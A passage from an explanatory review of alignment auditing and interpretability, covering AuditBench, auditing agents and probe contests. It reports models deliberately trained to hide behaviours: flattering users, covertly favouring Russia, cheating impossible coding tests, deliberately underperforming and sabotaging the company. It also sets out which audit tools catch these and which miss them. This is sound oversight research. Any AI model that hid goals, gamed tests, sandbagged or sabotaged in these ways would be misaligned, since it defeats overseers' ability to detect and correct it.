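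The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hid 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

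The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could use only ordinary chat. Its best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With that tool, another model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. A similar tool for prefilling reached 51.6 per cent. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have.

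The benefit of using internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, tools that used internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, which also penalised confessions directly, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall on any type of model, but they helped in some cases. When one model was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and governance. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and in 15 with the prefilling tool.

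An agent can also fail to use the right clue when a tool provides it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. AuditBench therefore measures both how informative a tool is and how well the agent uses it. A more capable agent might get more from the same features, but it might also get more from chat.

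Prompting doesn't always work either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, from 2025, in which investigators with access only to the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed. This failure is a good reason to try using internals, but it isn't evidence that they would solve the problem.

### Assessments of released models

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that used a test model's internals to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked this by other means. Another agent, which only talked to test models, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in them. Anthropic developed that agent to assess Claude 4, and the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and risks,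 describes behaviours the agent found.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy version of the problem, and their behaviour alone may have been enough to catch them.

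It is harder to tell what internals add when auditing a real model, because nobody knows in advance what the audit should find. In 2025, researchers studying activations found reason to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test result. In 2026, researchers used activations to trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty training data. Researchers had not reached either finding from behaviour alone. But neither case compared teams with and without access to internals, so a team without access might have reached the same conclusions.

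### Access, features and mechanisms

The best-supported claim is that some access to internals helps. A linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, and Smith and colleagues expect such probes to monitor models with little compute. But Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody looks at the direction it finds. In AxBench, access also gave little advantage, since prompting a language model to judge the text detected concepts nearly as well as the best probes.

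The evidence for sparse features is mixed. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this is because sparse features are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, a distinction Google DeepMind's team had already noticed. This explanation fits most of the results, but simpler methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse feature that revealed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that an ordinary probe could reveal them as well.

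These contests provide almost no evidence about reverse-engineered mechanisms, because none of them gave anyone a circuit to use. An auditor can discover that a model flatters people without knowing how it computes the flattery. The results therefore don't show that reverse-engineering is useless, but its supporters can't cite the success of probes as evidence for it.

### Whether the contests are fair

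Marks thinks probing contests were a poor test. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a linear probe is designed to find whatever direction best fits the labels. A commenter added that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the dataset's, in which case a feature that accurately captured the model's concept would classify the data less well than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter suggested testing how well each predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

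A Google DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, since detecting harmful intent matters in practice. The researcher added that the team had changed direction because of several failed applications and the known flaws of autoencoders, not because of one comparison. These are reasonable grounds for choosing what to work on next, but much weaker grounds for judging basic research, which may produce better tools than those tested.

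Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For example, a model might output what people believe instead of what it internally represents as true, and the two answers could agree in all the available data. In an earlier experiment, Marks and others removed the gender features from a classifier that inferred people's occupations partly from their gender, without using examples that separated gender from occupation. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the problem was easier than it had seemed.

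A fairer contest would use a problem where supporters expect internals to help most. Every team would get the same chat tools, training data and time, but only some would get access to the models' internals. Some of the models would be harmless, so that the contest could count false alarms. Sceptics would have good reason to change their minds if the teams with internals won repeatedly, including on models trained in unfamiliar ways. If those teams kept losing as the tools improved, supporters would have to give up the claim that internals help with such problems.

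Testing reverse-engineering would take one more comparison. Two teams would get the same probes and features, and one of them would also get a circuit that explains how the model produces the behaviour. Both would then predict when the behaviour will appear on new kinds of input and which changes to the model will stop it. If the circuit did not change the predictions, it would have had no practical use in that case, even if it were correct.
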